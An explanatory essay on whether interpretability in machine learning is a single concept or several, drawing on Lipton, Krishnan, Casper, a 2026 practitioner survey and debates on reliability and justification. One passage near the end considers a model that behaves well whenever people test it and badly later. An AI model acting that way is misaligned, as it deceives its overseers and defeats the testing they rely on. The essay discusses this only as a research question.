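# Is interpretability one concept or several different aims?

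## What people mean by interpretability

Interpretability is, roughly, the degree to which people can understand a machine-learning model. People use the term most often for neural networks, the models behind chatbots and image recognition. Some researchers mean the ability to follow a model's calculation by hand. Others mean a sentence of explanation shown with an output, or knowledge of what each internal part of a network does. They disagree about whether these are versions of one concept.

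A neural network computes its output through many steps of simple arithmetic. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the figures on a loan form, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit, or "neuron", in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds the products and applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 has an activation of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. The next layer takes these activations as its inputs, and so on until the last layer produces the output. The weights start out random, and during training an algorithm, not a person, adjusts them after each attempt to make the right answer slightly more likely.

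Anyone who has the model can read every weight and record every activation, yet people call neural networks black boxes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes this as the conventional wisdom of decades. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares the available data to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each neuron, but says the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation" and are little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, the philosophers Beisbart and Räz (2022) argue that so many neurons affect one another that scientists cannot easily match their activity to features a person would recognise in the data. Even people with full access to the numbers still lack something, and the dispute over interpretability is largely about what they lack.

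### Lipton's inventory

In *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a post on the data-science site KDnuggets, Zachary Lipton argued that interpretability must be something other than accuracy. Anyone can measure a model's accuracy, even if the model is opaque, but people call only some accurate models interpretable.

A year later, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a workshop paper revised in 2018, gave the first full statement that the word covers several ideas. Lipton noted that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. Either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined. Lipton's reading of the literature suggested that it was ill-defined and that interpretability was "not a monolithic concept". The paper sorted the ideas into two groups. One group, transparency, concerns how the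 model works, and Lipton divided it into three kinds.

*Simulatability* is the strictest sense. It requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A lender's scorecard that adds two points for each late payment and three for heavy debt, and refuses anyone with five or more, easily meets this standard. "Reasonable time" is a matter of judgment, though Lipton thought the limits of human cognition keep the vagueness within a few orders of magnitude. A large model can also take little work to follow for a single prediction. A decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) that is twenty questions deep can have over a million endpoints, far too many to survey, but any single prediction takes only twenty steps.

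*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive meaning. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that corresponds to the plain description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymised or heavily processed inputs is therefore not decomposable, even if it is tiny.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data no one has seen yet. Deep networks have no such guarantee. A person could understand the training procedure in this way and still be unable to explain a particular output.

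Lipton's other group is post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanations, which give useful information about a model without describing its mechanism. For example, a classifier might label a tumour malignant and show the earlier tumours whose activations most resemble this one's. A doctor learns something from the comparison, but not how the network computed the label. Such explanations can be plausible but wrong. Lipton discusses systems in which one model acts and a second model, trained on people's explanations, generates the commentary. This setup does not guarantee that the commentary is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the first model performs.

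Human beings are an awkward test case for the inventory. A loan officer has none of the three kinds of transparency, since no one can step through the officer's neurons, but can give reasons when asked. Anyone who calls people interpretable is therefore using the after-the-fact sense, and an opaque network might also be interpretable in that sense. Lipton saw a contradiction here between two popular notions, and also doubted the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than networks in every sense.

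Researchers wanted interpretability for reasons as mixed as their methods: to trust models, to form hypotheses about causes, to be confident that a model will carry over to new conditions, to give human decision-makers extra information, and to make fair and ethical decisions. Lipton advised that any claim about interpretability should first fix a specific definition, and the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* repeats this advice.

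### One loan refusal, four questions

Much confusion about interpretability comes from treating four different things as one. A single case can show how they differ. Suppose a bank uses a network to estimate the chance that an applicant will default, and refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20%. The network estimates 23% for one applicant, so the bank refuses them.

An **explanation** is an account of what produced the refusal. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum (here, the refusal) and whatever explains it the explanans. The explanans might be that two late payments on the applicant's record raised the estimate from 15% to 23%. That describes how the model works, but it doesn't explain why people with late payments default more often, if they do. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses a similar lending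 example to distinguish explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works.

**Understanding** is a person's grasp of the explanation, and it varies with the person. An analyst at the bank may be able to say, without running the network again, that the same applicant with a clean record would have got the loan. The applicant may read the same printout and understand no more than before. Beisbart and Räz report that some philosophers think understanding consists partly in abilities like the analyst's, as well as in knowing the explanation. For both people, the feeling of having understood is a poor guide to whether they have, because hindsight and overconfidence distort it.

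**Justification** means good reasons for the refusal, whatever caused it. If the network refused the applicant because of a postal district, citing the district correctly explains the refusal but may well not justify it. Conversely, the applicant might be unable to repay, which gives the bank a good reason to refuse, even if the network arrived at 23% through some quirk of its training data. Beisbart and Räz suggest that the "right to explanation" often read into European data-protection law is really aimed at justification, since people affected by a decision want the reasons for it. They add that giving those reasons still requires some explanation of how the decision came about, though not a full account of the model.

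**Reliability** is how often a model is correct under stated conditions. If 970 of every 1,000 approved applicants repay their loans, that long-run rate doesn't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant. A good explanation doesn't make decisions reliable either. A bank that decided by tossing a coin could explain every refusal completely, but its decisions would still be random.

The people an explanation is for may want any of these, and a designer cannot tell which from the word "interpretable". In Lipton's discussion of a refused loan, an applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, which calls for an explanation of the model. Or the applicant may want to contest a flawed premise and overturn the decision, which calls for a justification that can be challenged. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) adds that people may want proof that the decision-maker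 knows what a loan is. No technique for interpreting an ordinary credit model can provide that proof, because the model is only a fitted link between inputs and outcomes. Lipton complained that researchers kept citing the needs of doctors and borrowers but seldom asked them what they wanted.

### Explaining an output and explaining a network

Interpretability tools differ in what they explain, and many explain single predictions. A saliency map measures how much the output would change if each pixel of an image changed slightly, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Another method makes many varied copies of one input, records the output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For the refused loan, it might show that small changes in late payments affect the estimate a lot and small changes in income hardly affect it. Both methods describe how the network behaves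 near one input. Lipton warned that changing a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map.

Mechanistic interpretability has a larger aim, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes as explaining how trained networks work by uncovering their underlying mechanisms. Researchers in this field intervene inside the model. In one standard experiment, they run a language model on one prompt, record the activations of certain components, and insert them while the model processes a second prompt. Quanta Magazine describes this as something like copying and pasting mental states. Suppose the first prompt asks where the Eiffel Tower is and the second asks about the Colosseum. If the answer to the second changes from Rome to Paris, the copied components probably carry the location. Researchers have used the technique to find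 where a model stores particular facts, but the results can be hard to interpret. Sometimes an edit elsewhere in the network also changes the fact, and sometimes, when researchers switch a component off, other components take over its function.

The boundary of mechanistic interpretability is not sharp. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field narrowly, including only explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things really present in it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out false. Others use the term more loosely. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a piece of information off a network's activations. Probing is older than mechanistic interpretability, but researchers in the field adopted it, and many people now class it as a mechanistic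 method.

Within the mechanistic camp, people who seem to be measuring the same thing can get very different numbers. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the units the essay counts) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, wrote in response that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarised MIT Technology Review's coverage. The two figures need not conflict. Cammarata's is close to decomposability because it counts parts that a person can describe, though the essay concedes that the share depends on what one views as "one thing". Someone could know the main job of most parts and still know very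 little about how billions of them combine to produce an answer, which is closer to what Hilton's figure seems to be about. Without a fixed definition, a reader cannot tell how far the field has progressed.

### Four readings

There are at least four ways to take the concept, and each makes a different bet about what researchers will find.

One view is that interpretability is a single property of a model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) comes close to this view. It treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's mathematical form, independent of the data, of anyone's knowledge of the subject, and of the values of the weights. On this definition, a loan model that runs on anonymised columns is as interpretable as one that runs on "income" and "late payments", which conflicts with Lipton's notion of decomposability.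 The paper also says that fully understanding a model's structure depends on access, openness, documentation and reproducibility, and that these vary independently of how well anyone can analyse the computations. This is a little hard to reconcile with interpretability being a single property. The view would have more support if models ranked in the same order regardless of who was asking and for what purpose, and if the various measures of interpretability rose and fell together.

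**Interpretability as one relation between model, audience and purpose.** Here it makes no sense to call a model interpretable without adding for whom and for what. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) builds the audience into the training problem itself:

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(z;\theta),\,y)\quad \text{such that } f \text{ is "interpretable" for } h$$

In words, the task is to find the weights θ that bring the model f's predictions from inputs z as close as possible to the correct answers y, subject to the condition that f be interpretable for some target h. The paper itself puts "interpretable" in quotation marks and grants that the formal conditions for it remain an open question. Purpose does not appear in the formula and would have to enter through those conditions. Evidence for this reading would show that ratings of the same model change with the audience or the task,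 and that different measures agree once both are fixed. Suppose engineers and loan officers rank a set of models in opposite orders, but within each group the models that people can predict best are also the ones whose parts they can describe best. That would suggest that interpretability is a single relation between a model, an audience and a task, rather than a single property of the model. It would not make interpretability a matter of taste. Beisbart and Räz point out that audiences give different weight to different questions, but that whether a given question has been adequately answered is an objective matter.

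Lipton treats interpretability as a cluster of separate properties. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explanation methods, develops this view by defining five capacities: whether an observer can assign meaning to the input data, whether an observer can understand the mechanisms relevant to a question, whether someone can construct an account of a result for a given audience, whether an added method can extract information from a trained model, and whether the recipient can understand the account. The framework separates what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand, so it allows for a perfectly transparent model whose decisions a borrower can't understand. The cluster view would gain support if measures of interpretability disagreed even with the same audience and purpose, for example if a change to a model made its parts easier to describe but its outputs harder to work out.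 *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes to derive the properties from a small set of mathematical principles, and opposes the view, which it attributes to Murphy, that no universal definition exists or ever will. If the derivations captured what people measure in practice, the properties would have a common basis, which would count against the cluster view.

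On one reading, "interpretability" is a label for whatever helps people reach other goals, such as safe medical decisions or fair lending. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity in medical models as a problem insofar as it may undermine two purposes, making sure that a model works beyond the cases it was built on and getting good joint decisions from clinicians and machines. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to evaluate interpretability research by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. They do not propose to drop the term, whereas the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that researchers can state and pursue the goals without it. One way to test this reading is to pursue the goals directly. If bias audits and reliability trials deliver everything people wanted, interpretability was only a label.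 If understanding keeps turning out to be the best route to many unrelated goals, it looks more like money, to which Beisbart and Räz compare it, because it is a means to so many ends that it would be foolish to give up.

The cluster reading and the label reading can both be true, because the first is about how many properties there are and the second is about why people want them. A bank might want simulatability so that a clerk can check a refusal by hand, and algorithmic transparency so that next year's retraining brings no surprises. The bank would call both properties interpretability, though they serve different goals.

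## The argument that interpretability is undefined and dispensable

If "interpretability" is only a label for means to other goals, researchers could stop using the word and talk about the goals. Maya Krishnan argues for something close to this in *Against Interpretability* (*Philosophy and Technology*, 2020). Krishnan challenges the widespread belief that machine learning has an important "black box problem", and makes two independent arguments. The first is that the word "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. The second is that people often want interpretability for the sake of something else, which they may be able to get in another way.

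### The argument step by step

The strand about the concept runs roughly as follows.

1. An algorithm is interpretable if people can understand it.
2. This does not settle what they have to understand. It could be the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it.
3. These are different things. In particular, the causal path through a network does not straightforwardly supply a justification for the output.
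4. Without an adequate account of a concept, nobody can assess whether a technical property is the right formal definition of it.
5. Interpretability has no adequate account. So nobody can assess whether a given technical property defines it, and the word is hard to use in solving the problems that made people ask for it.

The strand about value starts afresh.

6. In many cases where people cite a black box problem, they want interpretability as a means to a further end, such as justification or non-discrimination.
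7. People can pursue those ends in ways that involve nothing like an interpretation of the algorithm.
8. Anyone who describes the problem as a lack of interpretability has built one possible solution into the description, and will tend to overlook the others.
9. So, where possible, people should discuss the ends themselves.

Much of the first strand rests on the difference between causes and justifications. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. Even a complete and correct description would not tell the questioner whether the answer was any good.

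Krishnan writes that the causal process does not "straightforwardly" map on to a justification, which leaves room for an indirect connection. Sometimes there is one, because a causal explanation can show that a justification fails, even though it isn't a justification itself. In the loan example, whether the bank discriminated depends partly on what caused the refusal. If changing only the applicant's race changes the estimate, the bank can't clear itself by giving good reasons afterwards.

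A made-up proposal illustrates the fourth step. Suppose an engineer defines a model's interpretability by its number of non-zero weights, with fewer being better. The bank has one model with 10 weights on anonymised columns and another with 40 weights on columns such as "income" and "late payments". The anonymised model is more interpretable under this definition. Someone who finds that absurd will say the count measures the wrong thing, and the engineer will reply that it measures interpretability by definition. They could settle the dispute only by appealing to what "interpretability" meant before the engineer defined it, and Krishnan thinks the word had no meaning clear enough for that.

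### A fault that people found in the data

In 2015 Google's Photos app labelled Black people as gorillas, apparently because of a fault in its training data. Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the company had not included enough photos of Black people in that data, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures.

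Developers could easily miss this. Suppose 10,000 of the training photos show people, but only 100 of those show people with dark skin. A network that gets all 100 wrong can still get 99% of the people right, which looks like an excellent overall score. Training barely corrects the error either, because only one in every hundred photos of people pushes the weights in the right direction. But anyone who counts the photos by skin tone will notice the imbalance without having to examine the network's weights.

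Stephen Casper, who works on interpretability, turned the case into a parable in *EIS II*, a 2023 post in a series written from an engineer's point of view. Alice, an extremely skilled mechanistic interpretability researcher, finds a set of neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces and bodies. She writes a paper with five types of evidence for a detailed hypothesis about them. Another researcher edits the model as the hypothesis suggests, but the hypothesis turns out to be imperfect, and the edited model classifies many gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks at the training data, notices how few Black people are in it (a detail for which Casper cites Krishnan), and suggests retraining on more representative data. This mostly fixes the problem, with no side effects.

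Casper made up both outcomes, so the parable illustrates Krishnan's second strand but is not evidence for it. Google's actual response was less satisfying than Bob's solution. An executive promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces, but the immediate fix was to stop using the label. According to another article in the AI Incident Database, a spokesperson confirmed to Wired in 2018 that the app blocked "gorilla", as well as "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". The block on gorillas was still there five years later, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). A reader commenting on Casper's post pointed out the discrepancy between the parable and what Google did.

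So the real case supports a narrower claim than the parable does. People with inside knowledge found a likely cause without opening the network, but there is no public demonstration that retraining fixed the problem. Krishnan's advice to talk about ends is still useful, because it clarifies what is wrong with Google's fix. Blocking the label achieved the end of stopping the app from insulting people, but not the end of recognising what is in a photo.

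Bob's method also depends on knowing what to count. Bob looked at race because users had complained about it. Golubeva, in *On interpretability in AI*, describes a medical model whose performance varied strongly with image size and resolution, the imaging device, and the patient's age and ethnicity, even after an earlier fault had been corrected. Golubeva considers it very hard, and not always possible, to prevent such faults by making the data clean, balanced and complete, partly because developers would have to find and remove every irrelevant feature that happens to correlate with the right answer. Golubeva takes this as a reason to do interpretability research. It is a reason to want some way of finding faults that nobody suspected, but examining the network's internals is not the only possible way. A tester could also discover the difference between imaging devices by scoring the model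 separately on each.

Casper concludes that interpretability tools are interchangeable with other techniques for describing, evaluating and debugging models. A useful insight into a model can be a test score, a known bias in the dataset, a circuit of neurons, or the discovery that deleting 90% of the weights reduces performance by only 2%. Casper wants all of these judged by the same standard. Krishnan would have people talk about the ends instead of the term, while Casper would apply the term to anything that helps, but the two positions are much the same in practice. When one reader asked what alignment research (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) would *not* count as interpretability, the reply was that there isn't much, and an engineer learns very little from a term that broad.

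### Whether an unclear term has to go

Many useful words are vague or ambiguous. "Tall" is vague because it has borderline cases, but everyone knows it is about height, and people rarely misunderstand it. "Light" is ambiguous, since a light suitcase might weigh little or be pale. Krishnan's complaint is mostly about ambiguity, because "understandable" could apply to a prediction, a mechanism or a set of reasons.

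Ambiguity does damage when people don't notice it. Suppose a regulator orders a bank to make its loan decisions interpretable, meaning that applicants should be able to judge whether a refusal was justified. The bank's engineers take this to mean that outsiders should be able to inspect the model, so they publish its weights. They have complied with the order as they understood it, but a rejected applicant still has no basis for contesting the decision.

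People usually deal with an ambiguous word such as "light", though, by saying which meaning they intend, rather than by giving up the word. The first strand is therefore a good argument for Lipton's advice to fix a specific definition before making a claim, but a much weaker one for abandoning the term "interpretability".

Some researchers do define interpretability. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. This specifies what must be understood but not who the observer is. Miller also keeps justification separate from interpretability, so he can agree with Krishnan that causes are not justifications and still use the term "interpretability". Krishnan's argument still has some force, because the definition doesn't clarify "understand", and one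 author's definition doesn't help much if the next author uses another.

### How many papers define what they study

Six years after Krishnan's article, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked how often researchers define their terms. They collected papers from two recent years of each of three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and searched the abstracts for keywords. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers primarily about explaining machine-learning models, which left 617. They used the same model to answer 20 true-or-false questions about each paper, covering only what the papers claimed to do, not whether they did it well.

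The language model classified 77% of the papers as mainly proposing a new method, and only 11% as containing a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability. About 20% were mainly theoretical, but on closer inspection the theory usually dealt with side issues. The share with a definition showed no sign of rising over time. It stayed at 7% at NeurIPS from 2023 to 2024, and from 2024 to 2025 it fell from 16% to 10% at ICML and from 14% to 11% at ICLR, though some of these samples are small enough that the drops could be due to chance. A further check of two 2025 conferences in neighbouring fields found a definition in none of 79 computer-vision papers and about 4% of 108 language-processing papers.

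The 11% figure is uncertain. To test the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with it on 88% of them. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. If the model is wrong about one time in eight, a category as rare as "contains a definition" could consist largely of mistakes, or could be missing many papers that belong in it. The question was also strict. A paper with a clear definition in words would count as having none, although Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what is being explained and to whom. On the other hand, a high share would not have refuted Krishnan, because each paper could have used a different definition and the field would still lack a shared one.

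Their examples of what goes wrong without definitions are more informative than the percentage. One concerns the method that makes varied copies of an input and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The user has to choose how much to vary the copies, but Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the method doesn't make explicit which aspect of the explanation this choice is meant to control. Suppose the refused applicant earns 30,000 a year, and the bank's network ignores small differences in income but lowers its estimate sharply above 35,000. Varying income by up to 2,000 will show that it made no difference, while varying it by up to 20,000 will show that it mattered a great deal. Both results describe the network correctly, and the analyst has no principled way to choose between them without an account of what the explanation is supposed to capture.

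Some kinds of explanation avoid the problem. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the input that would have altered the decision. For an applicant with record $x$, a network $f$ and the bank's 20% limit, the task is

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x') \quad \text{such that } f(x') \le 0.20$$

The explanation is the record $x'$ that is closest to the real one, as measured by a distance $d$, among all the records the bank would have accepted. Someone has to decide how to measure distance, for instance how many thousands of income are equivalent to one late payment. Once they have, anyone can check whether a proposed explanation is right without a general theory of interpretability.

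The same researchers surveyed people who use these methods, asking each to describe a recent project. Of the 43 who replied, nine had used only models designed to be simple enough to follow, and the main results exclude them. Most of the remaining 34 were academics. They reported 40 distinct methods. The most popular type, which scores how much each input contributed to an output, had 24 users spread across 16 techniques. Just over half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 29% because rigorous research backed it.

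Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed they were because the explanations matched what they expected. One would expect these results if Krishnan were right that the concept gives people too little guidance.

But 26 of the 34 said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. If these reports are accurate, people can benefit from a tool without being able to define what it provides. The reports may not be accurate, though. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. A user who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one would also find it hard to judge how much it helped.

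Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that definitions usually come late, since deep learning worked long before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning's predictions measurably improved, whereas research on explanation has no such clear signal of progress. The main point of the first strand seems to be that an unclear concept does a lot of harm only in a field that can't measure its results independently. Moshkovitz and colleagues would keep the concept, but their remedy is close to Krishnan's advice. They want each paper to state a precise objective based on who will use the explanation and for what, and they don't accept "helps trust" as an application. They exempt research on model internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding.

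### Whether other means make interpretability dispensable

Krishnan concedes, in a passage Pedeferri quotes, that the article "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". The conclusion of the second strand is also qualified. It covers "many cases" and applies "where possible".

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) find it compelling that there are other solutions to the problems of opaque models, but deny that this is a reason to stop defining interpretability, especially when so many people conflate it with explanation and understanding. They are right as a point of logic, because whether a bank can prevent discrimination by other means has no bearing on whether "interpretability" can be given a clear meaning. They admit that scientists have no single notion of interpretation to rely on, so they propose that interpretation is something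 people do to an explanation to make it more understandable. This is more specific than "people can understand it", because it identifies what is supposed to become understandable. But it still relies on the word "understandable", so Krishnan could ask again what that means.

The existence of alternatives doesn't show that a means is dispensable, either. One would also have to show that the alternatives work in all the important cases and have no greater drawbacks, and that nobody wants the means for itself. Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's inference "too quick" because interpretability, like money, serves many ends, and because it may have value in its own right through its connection with understanding, which many people count among the ultimate goals of science.

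Their second ground is the weaker one, as they partly acknowledge. Scientists want to understand phenomena worth studying, and a bank's credit model may not be one. A better version is that scientists need to understand a model to learn from it about something else, such as tumours. But Beisbart and Räz report an objection from Emily Sullivan, who argues that scientists are limited here by uncertainty about how the model relates to the world, not by ignorance of its inner workings. On her account, a largely opaque network that identifies melanoma can still teach doctors about the disease if the link between the two is well established. The 2026 survey provides some support for both sides. Twenty of the 34 respondents wanted explanations to understand patterns in data, which is at least close to wanting understanding for its own sake. The same number wanted to enhance trust, and 18 wanted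 to debug or improve a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations.

Replacing interpretability by its ends is also difficult because people may not be able to state those ends fully. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton suggests that the demand for interpretability arises when the formal objective a model is trained on fails to capture the real consequences of using it. If the bank could list everything it cared about, it could test the network against the list. It asks to see how the network works partly because it suspects the list is incomplete. Google presumably had no written requirement that the app must never call a person a gorilla until the app did so. Krishnan's "where possible" allows for such cases, but they may be common, and they are often the ones that worry people most.

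The hardest case for the second strand is a model that behaves well whenever people test it and badly later on. Its test scores would not reveal the problem, and its training data might not either. Casper considers the objection that mechanistic interpretability deserves special status because it seems well suited to catching such models. Casper replies that many serious harms from AI involve no deception, so this case can't justify a general preference for mechanistic methods. Casper adds that other methods also help against deception, but leaves the argument for that to a later post. Until someone supplies that argument, Krishnan's claim that other means will do is least secure for deceptive models.

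Another of Casper's readers objected to comparing methods by their present results at all, because early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their theoretical promise, and people who judged them leniently turned out to be right. This is a fair argument for continuing to fund Alice's research, but it doesn't give a company with a faulty classifier any reason to try her edit before Bob's.

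## Pursuing reliability, justification and fairness directly

Krishnan's claim that people can achieve their aims without interpreting the model could be true of some aims and false of others. To find out, we can consider each aim separately and see how far a bank or a hospital gets using only the model's inputs, outputs and track record.

### Reliability from a track record

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs, even if nobody can say how the process works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) applies this view to machine learning, using an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher see a bird land on a branch, and both believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both are right, but only the expert's belief is justified, because the novice is guessing.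 The expert may be unable to describe how they recognised the bird. A network trained on millions of bird photographs is in much the same position, and people have a reason to believe its output if it is usually right. Smart and colleagues think anyone who relies on an opaque model already reasons this way, whether they realise it or not.

Medicine has many precedents for relying on something without understanding how it works. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) report his argument and oppose it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make the same point about paracetamol in *Justifiability and AI*. They add that people trust such drugs because of the trials behind them and the standing of the regulator, and would stop trusting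 them if they thought the regulator didn't care about safety.

How much a good record establishes is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a tester runs a model on 10,000 independent cases and it never fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

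So the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, or three in 10,000. For any large number of clean tests, the bound is roughly three divided by that number. A bound of 0.03% is good for many purposes, but a bank that handles a million applications could still see about 300 failures. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean tests.

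The bound also applies only to the mix of cases tested. If only 100 of the 10,000 cases come from one group of people, and there are no failures among them, the bound on that group's failure rate is about 3%, a hundred times weaker. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, and a hundred photographs of each of a hundred people are closer to 100 independent tests than to 10,000.

The largest assumption is that deployment resembles the tests. Suppose 5% of the cases in real use are of a kind the tests never included, and the model fails on one in ten of these. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, more than sixteen times the bound, and the test results could not have revealed this. Smart and colleagues mention that dragonflies have this problem. They find water by looking for polarised light, which works well until they come across a pool of oil. Oil polarises light even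 more strongly than water does, so they land in it and get stuck.

Grote describes the same thing happening to medical models. One model graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease better than expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. Many models that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays turned out to rely on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. London wants hospitals to test models as they test drugs, preferably in randomised trials. Grote objects that a model's results may not carry over from one hospital to the next, as people often assume a drug's results do. A model can fail even at another hospital in the same city.

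Other reliabilists ask for more than a good score. Durán and Jongsma would trust a medical model based on validation, checks that it holds up under altered conditions, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Grote likes these criteria but finds them too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma formally define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a very bad model would count as reliable.

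None of this shows that anyone has to look inside the network. Grote grants that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. Developers could train on more varied data or remove the misleading details. He doubts that either remedy is enough in medicine, partly because privacy rules keep datasets small. A simpler remedy is to test the model again at each new hospital before relying on it, which would have exposed the lighting problem in Thailand. Retesting doesn't help when the dangerous cases are rare or when waiting for the first failure is too risky. Knowing what the model relies on would be very useful then.

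### Justification without explanation

A bank with a very reliable model may still owe a refused applicant a reason. Babic and colleagues argue that the bank can give one without knowing how the model works. They rely on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is whatever moved someone to act, while a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the action, whether or not it moved the person. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood for the first time, knowing that the transfusion service will test it. Wanting the test is his motivating reason. But his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk, so he had more reason not to donate.

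Babic and colleagues' main analogy is with judges. An American appeals court asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound. It does not try to work out what the judge was really thinking, even if the judge is a former prosecutor who seems too favourable to the police. Babic and colleagues want to treat models similarly. Suppose a network puts a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney, and he asks why. The hospital could compare his need, his chances of surviving the operation and the years of good health he would gain with those of the patients ahead of him. This comparison would show whether his position is justified without referring to the network. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if they cannot explain it.

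Babic and colleagues don't think every decision has a justification. If 50 older White patients in poor health all came ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health, the decision would be hard to defend. Someone might try, perhaps by pointing out that the hospital had drawn lots and everyone had the same chance. Babic and colleagues leave open whether a justification should appeal to the process, the outcome or both. They think the answer depends on the context, and that drawing lots might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but not for kidneys in normal times.

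Their argument works well when people care about outcomes, but less well when they want promises about the process. Babic and colleagues accept that people may want race never to enter into such decisions, whatever the consequences. The hospital can't give Tom that assurance by citing his medical need, because it has to know whether race affected his place. It could change the race on his record and run the network again, but if the network picks up race from his address, the result might stay the same even though race affected it.

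The analogy with judges has a similar gap. Babic and colleagues grant in a footnote that an appeals court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Courts can usually ignore motives because bribery is rare. The chest X-ray models suggest that the equivalent problem is much more common in networks.

Another of their examples seems to count against them. They imagine a fair and fully transparent algorithm for allocating kidneys, except that driving a red sports car reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less, so understanding doesn't guarantee trust. But patients would be right to trust it less, and they know about the flaw only because someone read the algorithm. Someone testing it from outside would have found the flaw only if they had thought to vary the patient's car.

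Smart and colleagues raise a different objection. They accept that a good record can justify believing a model's output, but deny that it morally justifies using the output in life-changing decisions. They think such use is justified only if people can contest the decision and hold someone accountable for it. A risk score may correctly predict how many of 10,000 similar prisoners the police will arrest again, but a prisoner who receives a longer sentence because of it can't present extenuating circumstances to the model. Smart and colleagues propose human procedures around the model, which they call a moral "wrapper". They do not ask for an interpretable model, and they think many calls for explainability are probably misplaced.

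Such procedures may need only a modest explanation, as the refused loan shows. Suppose the two late payments on the applicant's record belong to someone else with the same name. To contest the refusal, the applicant has to learn that late payments mattered. The bank can establish this by deleting them and running the network again, without access to its weights or activations. Now suppose the applicant did miss the payments, but was in hospital at the time. The network has no input for that, so the applicant needs a loan officer with the authority to overrule it. Even a complete explanation of the network would not replace that authority.

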